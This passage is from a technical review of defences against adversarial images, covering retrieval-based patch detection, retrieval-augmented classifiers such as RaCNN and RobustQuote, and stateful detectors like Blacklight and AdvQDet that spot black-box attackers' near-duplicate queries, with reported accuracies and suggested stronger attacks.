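Quilting needs no knowledge of the attack, but an attacker can exploit the fact that it has to reproduce the query closely enough to classify it. VRAG does not change the image, but it needs stored examples that resemble the attack. Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a representative database and report failures when a patch blends into a noisy background.

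The paper describes its method as able to generalise to many kinds of patch. Its database includes square, round, triangular and realistic patches, but that variety doesn't show how the system handles a type missing from the database. ImageNet-Patch contains only ten patches, each pasted on 5,000 images, so even a test with new photographs may use patches already in the database. The tests also included the standard patch attack, which was one of the sources for the database.

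The experiment with Patch-Fool, an attack on vision transformers (a newer type of image network), comes closest to testing a new type of patch, because Patch-Fool is not among the database's named sources. Gemini with four examples scored 95.25% in the vision-transformer experiment with 50-pixel patches. This is encouraging, but Kazoom and colleagues do not present it as a test on a type of patch they withheld from the database.

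Tests of related defences suggest that new types of patch are a serious problem. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences for systems that locate people in images. VRAG was not among them, but several had learned from collections of known patches. One of these, NAPGuard, marks the area where it finds a patch. For a conventional noisy-looking patch attack, the overlap between the marked and true areas was 77% of their combined area. For two attacks that use natural-looking patches, it was 11% and 35%.

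Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on images with many more types of patch, but left out two types for testing. On one of these unseen types, the average precision for people, a detection score out of 100, rose from 4.17 to 71.29 with a defence called SAC, but only from 18.29 to 22.36 with another called Adyolo. Adding varied patches to VRAG's database might bring similar gains without retraining, but the benefit for unseen types could be just as uneven.

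Kazoom and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the database or designs a patch to avoid its contents. Such an attacker could also optimize the patch to keep the similarity between its CLIP features and those of every stored item below the 0.77 threshold. CLIP is public, and Croce and colleagues changed its features substantially with pixel changes of at most 8/255. A patch allows much larger changes, though it must still fool the classifier. If the search finds no match, the vision-language model judges the query without examples, and in that condition the four models scored only 54% to 60%. A more capable model might do better, but the attacker could try to fool it too.

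Zheng and colleagues tested defences against attacks designed for each one. The attacks got past several defences, including SAC, but one called PAD resisted them much better. They attribute this partly to PAD's use of a large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. Given that quilting was defeated, this is a weak reason for confidence, since an attacker may be able to approximate the gradients well enough.

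## Networks trained to consult reference images

VRAG put stored examples in the prompts of vision-language models that had not been trained to use them. Three other designs, one from 2018 and two from 2025, train a classifier to use features from reference images in place of some or all of the query image's own.

### Mixing the neighbours' features

Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, proposed the retrieval-augmented convolutional network (RaCNN). It labels a query as follows:

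1. Compute the query's features with an ordinary trained network, and find the K stored images whose features are closest. K is 5 or 10.
2. Compute a second set of features, φ, for the query x and for each neighbour x₁, …, x_K.
3. Score each neighbour by how well it matches the query: β_k = φ(x_k)ᵀ U φ(x), where U is a matrix that the network learns.
4. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: α_k = e^(β_k) / (e^(β₁) + … + e^(β_K)).
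5. Classify the mixture α₁φ(x₁) + … + α_Kφ(x_K).

Two neighbours with scores of 2 and 1, for example, get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The query's own features affect the choice of neighbours and their weights, but never reach the final classifier.

Suppose the features are two numbers, and the search returns two panda images, at (1, 1) and (3, 1), and a gibbon image at (2, 3). Every mixture lies in the triangle formed by these points, their convex hull. If an attack pushes the query's features to (40, −25), an ordinary classifier labels that point, which is unlike anything in its training data, but RaCNN still classifies a point inside the triangle.

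The attacker can still influence which point that is. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the mixture is (2.0, 1.2), close to the pandas. If the attack changes the weights to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the mixture moves to (2.0, 2.6), close to the gibbon. The attack may also change which neighbours the query retrieves. If all three are gibbons, the mixture lies among gibbon images whatever the weights are.

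The restriction is most useful when all the neighbours are pandas, because every mixture is then a mixture of pandas. But the classifier must still label every point in the triangle correctly, and ordinary training shows it only a few of them. Zhao and Cho therefore added local mixup, which draws random weights, mixes the neighbours' features and labels in those proportions, and trains the classifier on the result. In the example, a point with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets the label "50% panda, 50% gibbon". The original mixup method instead blends pairs of images from anywhere in the training set.

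On CIFAR-10 with five neighbours, local mixup raised clean accuracy from 72.57% to 75.60% and had a similar effect under attack. With ten neighbours, it changed the results by little more than a point. Zhao and Cho suggest this is because ten neighbours form 45 pairs, while five form ten, so training has far more combinations to cover.

### Seven attacks on RaCNN

The 2019 conference version, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples*, tests RaCNN against seven attacks. They are FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, CW, PGD, an older optimisation method called L-BFGS, and the Boundary attack, which uses only the labels the classifier returns.

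Zhao and Cho tested two kinds of attack. In the direct attack, the attacker had access to everything except the search engine and the stored images. In the retrieval attack, the attacker had access to the ordinary network that supplies the features for the search, and computed perturbations that fooled this network. The table shows results for the retrieval attack, with ten neighbours and local mixup. Perturbation size is the typical change to a pixel value, in steps on the 256-level scale. For ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the true label is among the five that the classifier rates most likely.

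| Images | Attack | Size | Ordinary network | RaCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 85.15% | 80.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 5.1 | 4.22% | 33.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 2.3 | 2.59% | 54.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 2.3 | 0.34% | 71.26% |
| SVHN | None | 0 | 95.48% | 92.49% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 7.2 | 21.61% | 43.49% |
| SVHN | BIM | 3.6 | 11.17% | 65.50% |
| SVHN | DeepFool | 3.6 | 4.28% | 84.10% |
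| ImageNet | None | 0 | 88.98% | 77.68% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 5.1 | 11.65% | 14.70% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 1.6 | 1.82% | 17.67% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 1.6 | 0.16% | 35.71% |

RaCNN did better than the ordinary network under every attack, but the perturbations were designed to fool the ordinary network. DeepFool stops as soon as it fools its target, so raising the limit on perturbation size hardly strengthens the attack. On ImageNet, doubling that limit lowered RaCNN's accuracy under DeepFool only from 35.74% to 35.71%.

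On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell much further under the direct attack than in the table. On ImageNet, the retrieval attack sometimes did more damage, probably because RaCNN used the same features there for the search and the mixture, so one perturbation could distort both the neighbours and their weights.

L-BFGS and CW were among the most effective direct attacks, while RaCNN resisted the Boundary attack best. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced this attack, which starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The attack needs no gradient, and it broke defensive distillation, which had relied on gradient masking, so RaCNN's result is some evidence that its robustness was not just masking. But the attack is slow, so Zhao and Cho ran it on only 200 ImageNet images.

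They ran PGD only on ImageNet, where RaCNN scored 25.9%, the figure Dubey and colleagues later quoted. Choosing the ten neighbours at random from a larger set of similar images raised this to 28.4%.

None of the seven attacks used a gradient through the search. In a footnote to the 2018 version, Zhao and Cho say they believe the missing gradient adds to the robustness against white-box attacks. Image quilting was defeated, so this possible dependence on a missing gradient is a reason to distrust the results. Zhao and Cho also treat the stored images as secret, although for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet these were the public training sets.

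In a stronger test, the attacker would hold the neighbours fixed for one round and compute the gradient through the weights, which change smoothly with the query, then search for neighbours again before the next round. The attacker could also move the query's features towards those of images from one wrong class, as Sitawarin and Wagner did with DkNN.

### The Delft classifier, a search with gradients

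A master's thesis at Delft University of Technology removes the obstacle to gradients, at least on paper. Braakman (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmentation for Adversarial Robust Visual Classification*, replaces the selection of a few neighbours with a weighted average over all the stored images. DINOv2, with no further training, computes the query's features e and the features k_i of each stored image, scaled to length 1. If s_i is the cosine similarity between e and k_i, the weight of stored image i is

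w_i = e^(s_i/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour the most similar images. The weighted average of the stored features is ê = Σ w_i k_i, and a small trained classifier labels the blend

(1 − α)e + αê

At α = 0, the model is an ordinary classifier on DINOv2 features. At α = 1, it receives only a mixture of stored features, as in RaCNN.

The main white-box test used 50 rounds of PGD on 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-100. The thesis also used the Square attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. This test used 250 images, with the same limits and up to 5,000 queries per image.

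| α | ImageNet: clean | PGD | Square | CIFAR-100: clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 78.7% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 80.0% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 79.0% | 64.7% | 59.2% | 80.1% | 74.7% | 38.0% |

Robustness to PGD appears only when the classifier relies entirely on the stored images. The thesis abstract reports 80.1% clean and 64.7% adversarial accuracy on ImageNet with one or two stored images per class, but the results table lists 79.0% clean accuracy for ImageNet and 80.1% for CIFAR-100. These results used up to 50,000 stored images, or 50 per ImageNet class. The claim about one or two images comes from a separate experiment, in which robust accuracy stopped rising at about 2,000 stored images but clean accuracy kept improving.

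If accurate, the 64.7% would exceed the score of the best ImageNet entry on RobustBench, which reaches 62.12% against perturbations a quarter of this size and relies on adversarial training. Braakman found that the accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell much faster than the method's as the perturbations grew. Those networks had trained for limits of 4/255 and 8/255, so they could be expected to do badly at 16/255. But other results in the thesis suggest that PGD didn't work against the Delft classifier.

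### Why PGD probably failed

The Square attack lowered accuracy more than PGD at the same perturbation size, although PGD had full access to the model. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 38.0% under Square and 74.7% under PGD. Athalye and colleagues list this among the signs of masked gradients, since an attacker with more information should do at least as well.

The robustness also depended on a very low temperature. In a test on CIFAR-100 with temperatures from about 0.000001 to 0.001, accuracy under PGD fell to zero as the temperature rose. A small example shows why a low temperature can disable PGD. Suppose that there are two stored images, one 0.01 more similar to the query than the other. The rate at which their weights respond to a change in this gap is w₁w₂/τ:

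| Temperature τ | Weights | Response to a change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 0.00001 | 1 and about 10^−434 | about 10^−429 |

A computer rounds the last number to zero. With a gradient of zero, PGD leaves every pixel unchanged. The formula has a gradient everywhere, but at this temperature it is no more useful than the gradient of an ordinary nearest-neighbour search. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had found the same problem in defensive distillation, where very large inputs to a similar formula made the gradients almost always zero.

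Another explanation, from Braakman, is that at a low temperature only the closest stored image counts, so a small shift in the query's features doesn't change the weights. This holds for small shifts, but an attack can cause larger ones. The attack by Pulfer and colleagues, which made image retrieval with DINOv2 fail almost completely, doesn't use the weights, so a low temperature wouldn't hinder it.

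The results for α = 0.99 also suggest that the attack changed the retrieved features. The query's own features make up only 1% of the blend at this setting. Since they have length 1, changing them alone could shift the blend by at most 0.02, which seems too little to reduce accuracy to zero. If the attack did change the retrieved features, the query's 1% matters mainly because it gives PGD a usable gradient.

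This suggests a test in which the attacker computes the perturbation with α at 0.99, or with a higher temperature, and then applies it to the classifier with α at 1 and the low temperature. Many of the perturbations would probably still work, because both versions use DINOv2 and the same stored images. The defense can't rely on secrecy to prevent this, because the thesis assumes that the attacker knows the stored images but can't alter them.

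An experiment in the thesis's supplement gives an idea of how much robustness might remain. It used a different feature network, ImageBind, and weighted 64 neighbours with a trained component like the one in RaCNN. On a collection of indoor scenes, with α = 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), accuracy fell from 72.3% to 25.3% after ten rounds of PGD and to 18.9% after 30. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to zero, so the stored images helped, but much less than in the main results.

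The design would work better with features that perturbations change less. In retrieval tests with perturbations of size 4/255, Croce and colleagues found that ordinary CLIP features failed completely, while an adversarially trained version usually still found images similar to the query. Braakman leaves open whether a classifier of this kind could have a formal guarantee. Wu, Zhang and Huang prove one for a related task, finding the single most similar image, in *RetrievalGuard* (2022). They smooth the feature network so that its output can change only at a limited rate, then calculate an ℓ2 size below which no perturbation can make a correct search result wrong.

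### RobustQuote and its random references

*RobustQuote* (Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima, 2025) is a defense for vision transformers that selects its reference images at random, so an attacker can't know which ones the network will use for a given query. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector of features, called a token, for each. An additional class token gathers information from the patch tokens as they pass through a series of blocks, and the network predicts the label from the class token at the end.

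RobustQuote adds a block after the seventh of the network's 12 blocks. For each batch of queries, the system draws one training image from every class, which gives ten references for CIFAR-10. These pass through the same first seven blocks as the query. The new block then does two things:

- **Quotation.** It compares the query's class token with those of the references, and replaces it with a weighted mixture of theirs.
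- **Rectification.** It adds a correction to the query's patch tokens. In the version that the paper describes as its main one, the block finds the query patches most like those in the references and uses them to adjust the patches that differ most.

The network learns to make large corrections for perturbed images and small ones for clean images. The loss function penalizes it if the correction for a clean image is more than half as long as the correction for its perturbed version. Training otherwise follows the TRADES method.

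The mixture works like RaCNN's, but the attacker can't change which images go into it. However, the references always include every class, so the attacker only has to shift the weights. In the two-dimensional example, this is like a triangle with a different animal at each corner. The perturbation can also affect the label in a second way, because the query's patch tokens continue through the last five blocks and pass information to the new class token.

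The experiments tested DeiT3-T, a small transformer, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The attacker knew the network and the pool of reference images, but computed each perturbation with a different draw of references from the one used for the final label. The table compares RobustQuote with ordinary TRADES training and with ARD+PRM, a form of adversarial training for vision transformers. CW here means PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss.

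| Images | Method | Clean | PGD, 100 rounds | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.41% | 49.38% | 46.19% | 45.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | ARD+PRM | 80.57% | 50.46% | 47.62% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | RobustQuote | 78.54% | 60.10% | 59.87% | 47.26% |
| ImageNette | TRADES | 82.42% | 56.08% | 55.75% | 54.70% |
| ImageNette | ARD+PRM | 85.32% | 56.28% | 56.69% | 55.46% |
| ImageNette | RobustQuote | 82.73% | 61.89% | 61.71% | 55.97% |

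On CIFAR-10, RobustQuote beat ARD+PRM by 12.2 points under CW but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack. Lemarchant and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to AutoAttack's repeated attempts on each image. RobustQuote draws new references for each attempt, and an image counts as a failure if any attempt succeeds, so AutoAttack benefits from the weakest draw.

A real attacker could do the same by submitting an image repeatedly. If a perturbed image got a wrong label with 20% of the possible draws, the chance of at least one wrong label in five submissions would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

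The correction term adds almost nothing to accuracy under attack. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.53% under CW and 47.24% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.87% and 47.26% in the main results. These main results match the paper's figures for a different version of the correction, which rebuilds the patches from the references. With the version the paper describes as the main one, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.85%, slightly lower than with no correction.

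The references also make the network slower. Labelling a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images took 170 milliseconds instead of 66. ImageNet would need 1,000 references for each draw, and Lemarchant and colleagues acknowledge that the method is inefficient with so many classes.

### What the attacker doesn't know

An attacker can compute gradients through every step of RobustQuote, and the experiments show that these gradients are useful. PGD did more damage than the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, and accuracy fell to 2.84% when the perturbation limit rose to 128/255. But accuracy was slightly higher after 100 rounds of PGD (60.10%) than after 20 (59.34%), probably because the additional rounds tailored the perturbation to references that the network then didn't use.

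When the attacker knew the exact references, accuracy under PGD and CW fell by 3.8 to 12.8 points, to within 0.8 points of the ordinary TRADES network's accuracy. Most of the advantage over adversarial training therefore comes from the attacker not knowing which references were drawn. According to the published peer-review record, a reviewer raised this drop and asked for a remedy. Lemarchant and colleagues replied that the system can select the references on its own server after the attacker has submitted the image.

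That prevents the attacker from knowing the references, but knowing them may not be necessary. With about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, CIFAR-10 allows roughly 10^37 possible sets of references. Image quilting had far more combinations, yet an attack defeated it by averaging gradients over a sample of them. An attacker could do the same to RobustQuote by drawing sets of references from the public training images.

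Lemarchant and colleagues mention attacks of this kind and argue that a large pool protects against them, but they report no test of this, and neither reviewer asked for one. A larger pool makes a particular draw harder to guess but has little effect on the average over draws. No other group appears to have published an attack on RobustQuote or the Delft classifier. The closest published test used a targeted form of PGD, which aims at one wrong class and therefore at one reference in each draw. Although this attack does not average over draws, it reduced RobustQuote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50.34%, removing most of its lead over adversarial training.

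## Spotting attackers by their near-duplicate queries

Stateful detection compares each query with earlier queries instead of with stored photographs. It looks for the near-duplicates that a black-box attacker submits, usually by the hundreds or thousands, while working towards an adversarial example.

### Why an attacker's queries are so alike

A white-box attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the loss, but an attacker who sees only outputs has to estimate this by experiment. One way is to add a faint random pattern to the image, submit the result and see how the score for the correct class changes. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the pattern points in a useful direction. Combining the results for many patterns gives an approximate gradient. The patterns have to be faint because a gradient describes the classifier's behaviour only very close to an image.

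Many services return a label without a score, and most small changes to an image don't change the label. An attack called NES deals with this by submitting many images close to a chosen point and counting how often each label comes back. With its usual settings, it sends 50 queries at each of four points, so a single step takes 200 queries. The Boundary attack, which Zhao and Cho used against RaCNN, also moves in small steps and checks the label as it goes.

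In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) ran the NES and Boundary attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. On average, NES needed about 325,000 queries to produce an adversarial example, and the Boundary attack needed about 14,700. An attack's queries are far closer together than ordinary pictures are. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that the average distance between consecutive attack queries on ImageNet was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between randomly paired photographs.

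### A learned distance to earlier queries

The detector of Chen and colleagues keeps a history of each user's queries and handles a new one as follows:

1. Pass the image through an encoder, a small neural network that turns it into 256 numbers.
2. Find the 50 stored queries from the same user whose encodings are closest, and average their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, report an attack, close the account and clear its history.
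4. Otherwise, store the encoding and return the label.

The encoder starts as an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Further training uses pairs of similar images, each consisting of a photograph and a slightly shifted, rotated, brightened or otherwise altered copy, and pairs of different photographs. If e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of a similar pair, and e₃ and e₄ those of a different pair, training reduces

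‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

The first term pulls similar images together, and the second pushes different ones apart until their squared distance reaches 10. Two different photographs at a squared distance of 4 add 6 to the total, while a pair at 12 adds nothing.

Plain pixel distance would work poorly for detecting such copies. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image makes it look only slightly brighter to a person, but moves it by 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.77. A full 8/255 perturbation moves it by only 1.74.

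Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived as queries in random order. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-alarm rate, so an attacker must spread the queries further apart. This benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours.

NES set off an average of 6,377 alarms per adversarial example, and the Boundary attack set off 288. That is one alarm for every 51 queries for both attacks, the highest rate possible, because the history has to refill with 50 queries after each alarm. Both attacks still succeeded every time. The detector makes an attack harder, since an attacker who loses an account at each alarm needs hundreds or thousands of accounts, each perhaps tied to a phone number or credit card.

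### Blacklight and its fingerprints

An attacker with several accounts can divide the queries among them, so later detectors keep one query history for all users. This history grows quickly, which makes comparing whole images too slow. Li, Shan and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel.

Their detector, Blacklight, stores a short fingerprint of each query instead. It uses a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number. The same input always gives the same number, but nobody can feasibly work back from the number to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, the steps are:

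1. Divide the brightness scale from 0 to 255 into bands 50 levels wide, and replace each pixel value with the number of its band.
2. Write the rows of the image one after another as a single sequence.
3. Slide a window of 20 values along the sequence, one value at a time, and hash the contents of each window together with a secret random value called a salt. This gives 3,053 hashes.
4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
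5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any one earlier fingerprint.

A toy example shows how small changes affect the fingerprint. The image has six pixels, each window holds three values, and the fingerprint keeps all the hashes. A window's hash is the remainder when its three band numbers, read as one number, are divided by 83.

| | Original | Every value + 5 | Every value + 8 |
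|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 112, 120, 143, 64, 70, 208 | 117, 125, 148, 69, 75, 213 | 120, 128, 151, 72, 78, 216 |
| Bands | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 4 |
| Windows | 222, 221, 211, 114 | 222, 221, 211, 114 | 223, 231, 311, 114 |
| Hashes | 56, 55, 45, 31 | 56, 55, 45, 31 | 57, 65, 62, 31 |

Adding 5 to every pixel leaves all four hashes unchanged. Adding 8 moves the third pixel across the boundary at 150, which changes the hashes of the three windows that contain it, even though all three versions look the same to a person.

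A real image keeps more of its hashes, because one value that changes band affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows. Suppose the pixel values are spread evenly across the scale and all rise by one level. About 2% change band, and if these are scattered at random, about a third of the windows contain at least one. The other windows keep their hashes, so roughly 33 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint should still match, which is enough to raise an alarm. Larger shifts soon change most of the hashes. Blacklight therefore depends on each query being very close to some earlier query, and the finished adversarial example need not match the original photograph.

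Each fingerprint consists of fifty 32-byte hashes, or 1,600 bytes, so a million fingerprints take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Li, Shan and colleagues could check a query against 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds. Blacklight rejects flagged queries instead of closing accounts. The table compares Blacklight with the earlier detector on CIFAR-10, against an attacker who continues after each alarm for up to 100,000 queries. HSJA is a faster successor to the Boundary attack.

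| Attack | Queries flagged, Chen and colleagues | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, Chen and colleagues | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HSJA | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The earlier detector clears the history after each alarm, so it can't flag much more than one query in 51, or about 2%. Comparing it with Blacklight on the share of queries flagged therefore puts it at a disadvantage, because it relies on closing accounts. But if new accounts are cheap, that low share is the weakness that matters. Blacklight rejects nearly every attack query, so the attacker doesn't get the answers that the attack needs.

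### The price of a stricter threshold

Both detectors flag a query when its similarity to earlier ones passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also flags more genuine users. Li, Shan and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 and tested it against perturbations four times the usual size. Detection of the Boundary attack rose from 40% to 95%, while the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. At that rate, a service with a million genuine queries a day would wrongly flag about 7,400 of them.

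Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a formal limit. In the one-dimensional version of their model, an image is a single number. The detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and flags a query if an earlier one gave the same result. Each genuine image belongs to its own whole number, and a false alarm occurs when it strays far enough to round to another. The attacker submits an image and then a copy with random noise of standard deviation β. If f is the false alarm rate, then

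detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − f) × P(|noise| > 0.5)

Noise larger than 0.5 changes the rounded value even if the image starts in the middle of its interval, where changing the value takes the most noise. With β = 0.25, the noise exceeds 0.5 about 4.6% of the time, so a detector with 1% false alarms can catch at most 95.5% of the noisy copies. With β = 0.5, the limit falls to 68.6%, and accepting 20% false alarms would raise it only to 74.6%.

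The limit is much tighter when a detector requires every value in an image to round the same way. With 3,072 values and β = 0.15, the chance that none of them leaves its interval is at most about 7%. The paper's formula for several dimensions gives a much looser bound. Blacklight avoids the problem by counting shared hashes, so a partial match is enough.

Hooda and colleagues also proved a limit for features that change smoothly with the image. This limit matters little in practice because it starts to restrict detection only once the noise is about as large as the average distance between two genuine images. Their experiments are better evidence. The researchers sampled a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the source of CIFAR-10, and varied the thresholds of Blacklight and a 2023 detector called PIHA. PIHA blurs the image, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in blocks of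 7 by 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours. For both detectors, higher detection rates always came with more false alarms, and stronger noise made this trade-off worse.

### Near-duplicates from genuine users

Blacklight's low false alarm rates were measured on collections of mostly unrelated photographs. Real users may send several pictures of the same scene, and a camera may send almost identical frames all day. In *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues submitted the frames of 100 randomly chosen videos from YouTube Faces, a face recognition training set. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames and PIHA flagged 23.66%.

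Their own detector, QPA, flagged 0.23%. It uses PIHA's features for colour images, but judges a whole group of related queries instead of a single pair:

1. Link each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless their similarity is too low. The links build up a graph, a network of connected queries.
2. Score each connected group by adding up the similarities on its links.
3. Use a statistical test to pick out groups whose scores are far above the rest.
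4. Pass the groups with more than 15 queries to a small neural network, which has learned to recognise the shape of an attack.

The total score can reveal an attack even if no two queries are very similar. Two genuine photographs with a similarity of 0.6 form a group with a score of 0.6. An attack with 200 queries, each after the first linked to an earlier one with a similarity of only 0.3, scores 59.7. The shape of the group is also evidence. An attacker typically tests many points around one image, takes a step and tests again, so the graph has a series of dense clusters. Video frames form smaller, more scattered groups as the light and camera angle change.

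In tests where 1% of queries belonged to an attack, QPA flagged 96% of the attack queries and 0.04% of the genuine ones. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with five for Blacklight and PIHA. Most attacks take hundreds of queries, so this delay seldom matters. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images for which an attack succeeded within ten queries, before QPA had a large enough group of queries to evaluate.

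### The direction and timing of the queries

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look for attack patterns in the changes between queries instead of in the images. Their detector, GWAD, subtracts each query from the next and measures the angle between successive differences. It collects the cosines of these angles in a histogram, and a trained classifier decides whether the histogram comes from an attack (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026, *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*). GWAD works best with a history of 256 queries.

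The supplement to *Mind the Gap* explains the patterns by how random quantities behave in high-dimensional spaces. For example, if an attacker adds three independent noise patterns of equal length, n₁, n₂ and n₃, to the same image, the successive differences are n₂ − n₁ and n₃ − n₂. Independent random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so the dot products between different noise patterns are close to zero, and the dot product of the two differences is close to −‖n₂‖². Each difference has a squared length of about 2‖n₂‖², so the cosine of the angle between them is very close to −0.5.

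Unrelated photographs would also give cosines averaging about −0.5, but with much more scatter, because photographs differ mainly in a few broad components such as overall brightness. Repeated steps in one direction would give cosines close to 1. Different attacks therefore produce different histograms, even when their step sizes vary.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) also uses the order of the classifier's scores as evidence. Its detector first groups similar queries with fingerprints like Blacklight's, but with wider brightness bands and some random rounding. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the class predicted for the first query and lists that class's score for every query in the group, in order of arrival. A statistical test then checks whether the scores depend on earlier ones.

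The test uses the autocorrelation of the scores. For neighbouring scores, it subtracts the mean from each score, multiplies each difference by the next, and divides the sum of these products by the sum of the squared differences. The scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have an autocorrelation of 0.4. The same scores in the order 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 have an autocorrelation of 0. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Lee and colleagues expect no such drift in frames from a surveillance camera.

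Blacklight and the new detector were both tested on 100 sequences of successive camera frames with a CIFAR-10 classifier and 100 with an ImageNet classifier. Blacklight flagged all 100 in the first test and 96 in the second, while the new detector flagged none. This is a clear improvement, but the frames came from a small number of cameras. If a car drives slowly towards a camera, the score for "car" may rise steadily without any attack.

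Lee and colleagues report a true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06 as their main results. The detector thus found practically all the attack queries. Their false positive rate is the share of flagged queries that were genuine, not the share of genuine queries that were flagged. The 0.06 is an average over five attacks on ImageNet, and the figure for the Boundary attack alone was 0.09. Blacklight's average was 0.42. If attacks were rarer than in this test, a larger share of the flagged queries would be genuine, even with the same detector.

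### AdvQDet and the traffic signs

Better features are another way to improve the trade-off between detection and false alarms. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted CLIP's image encoder so that altered copies of an image have similar features. They trained 20 additional vectors that the encoder receives along with each image, and left the encoder itself unchanged. For every training photograph, they made two altered copies, for example by cropping, and then used PGD to make a version of each copy perturbed by up to 8/255. Training pulled the features of the two clean copies together, did the same for the two perturbed copies, and pushed the features of other photographs away.

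AdvQDet flags a query if the cosine similarity between its features and those of any earlier query exceeds a threshold. Across seven attacks on five image collections, it needed an average of 2.66 queries to detect an attack, compared with 27.12 for Blacklight and 51.03 for PIHA. The minimum is two, since the first query has nothing to match. The Boundary attack accounts for most of Blacklight's high average. On the three collections of larger photographs, Blacklight needed between 238 and 297 queries to detect the Boundary attack, but at most about 11 on average for each of the other attacks.

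When AdvQDet flags a query, it returns the stored answer for the earlier image that the query resembles, so an attacker learns nothing new and a genuine user who sends the same photograph twice still gets a usable label. Wang and colleagues also consider the storage needs manageable, since a million users with 100 queries each would require about 191 gigabytes, or half that at lower numerical precision.

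Returning a stored answer is harmless only if the two images belong to the same class. Ali and colleagues tested this on the traffic signs of GTSRB, and counted the images that set off an alarm because they resembled an image of a different class:

| Traffic sign | Flagged at threshold 0.90 | Flagged at threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100.00% | 33.33% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.69% | 31.84% |
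| Speed limit 80 | 99.50% | 72.63% |
| Bump ahead | 76.66% | 40.00% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.09% | 6.66% |
| Pedestrian | 40.00% | 13.33% |
| Stop | 16.41% | 0.50% |

Wang and colleagues chose the looser threshold of 0.90 for larger photographs. They used 0.95 for traffic signs, so the right-hand column is the fairer test. Even there, the detector flagged nearly a third of the 30 signs and almost three quarters of the 80 signs.

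These false alarms can also cause wrong labels. If a photograph of a 30 sign matches an earlier photograph of an 80 sign, AdvQDet may return "80" even though nobody has attacked the system and the classifier would have labeled the sign correctly. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, and an encoder trained to ignore small changes may ignore those differences too. The stop sign, which has a distinctive shape, caused almost no false alarms at the stricter threshold.

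### Attacks that leave no trail

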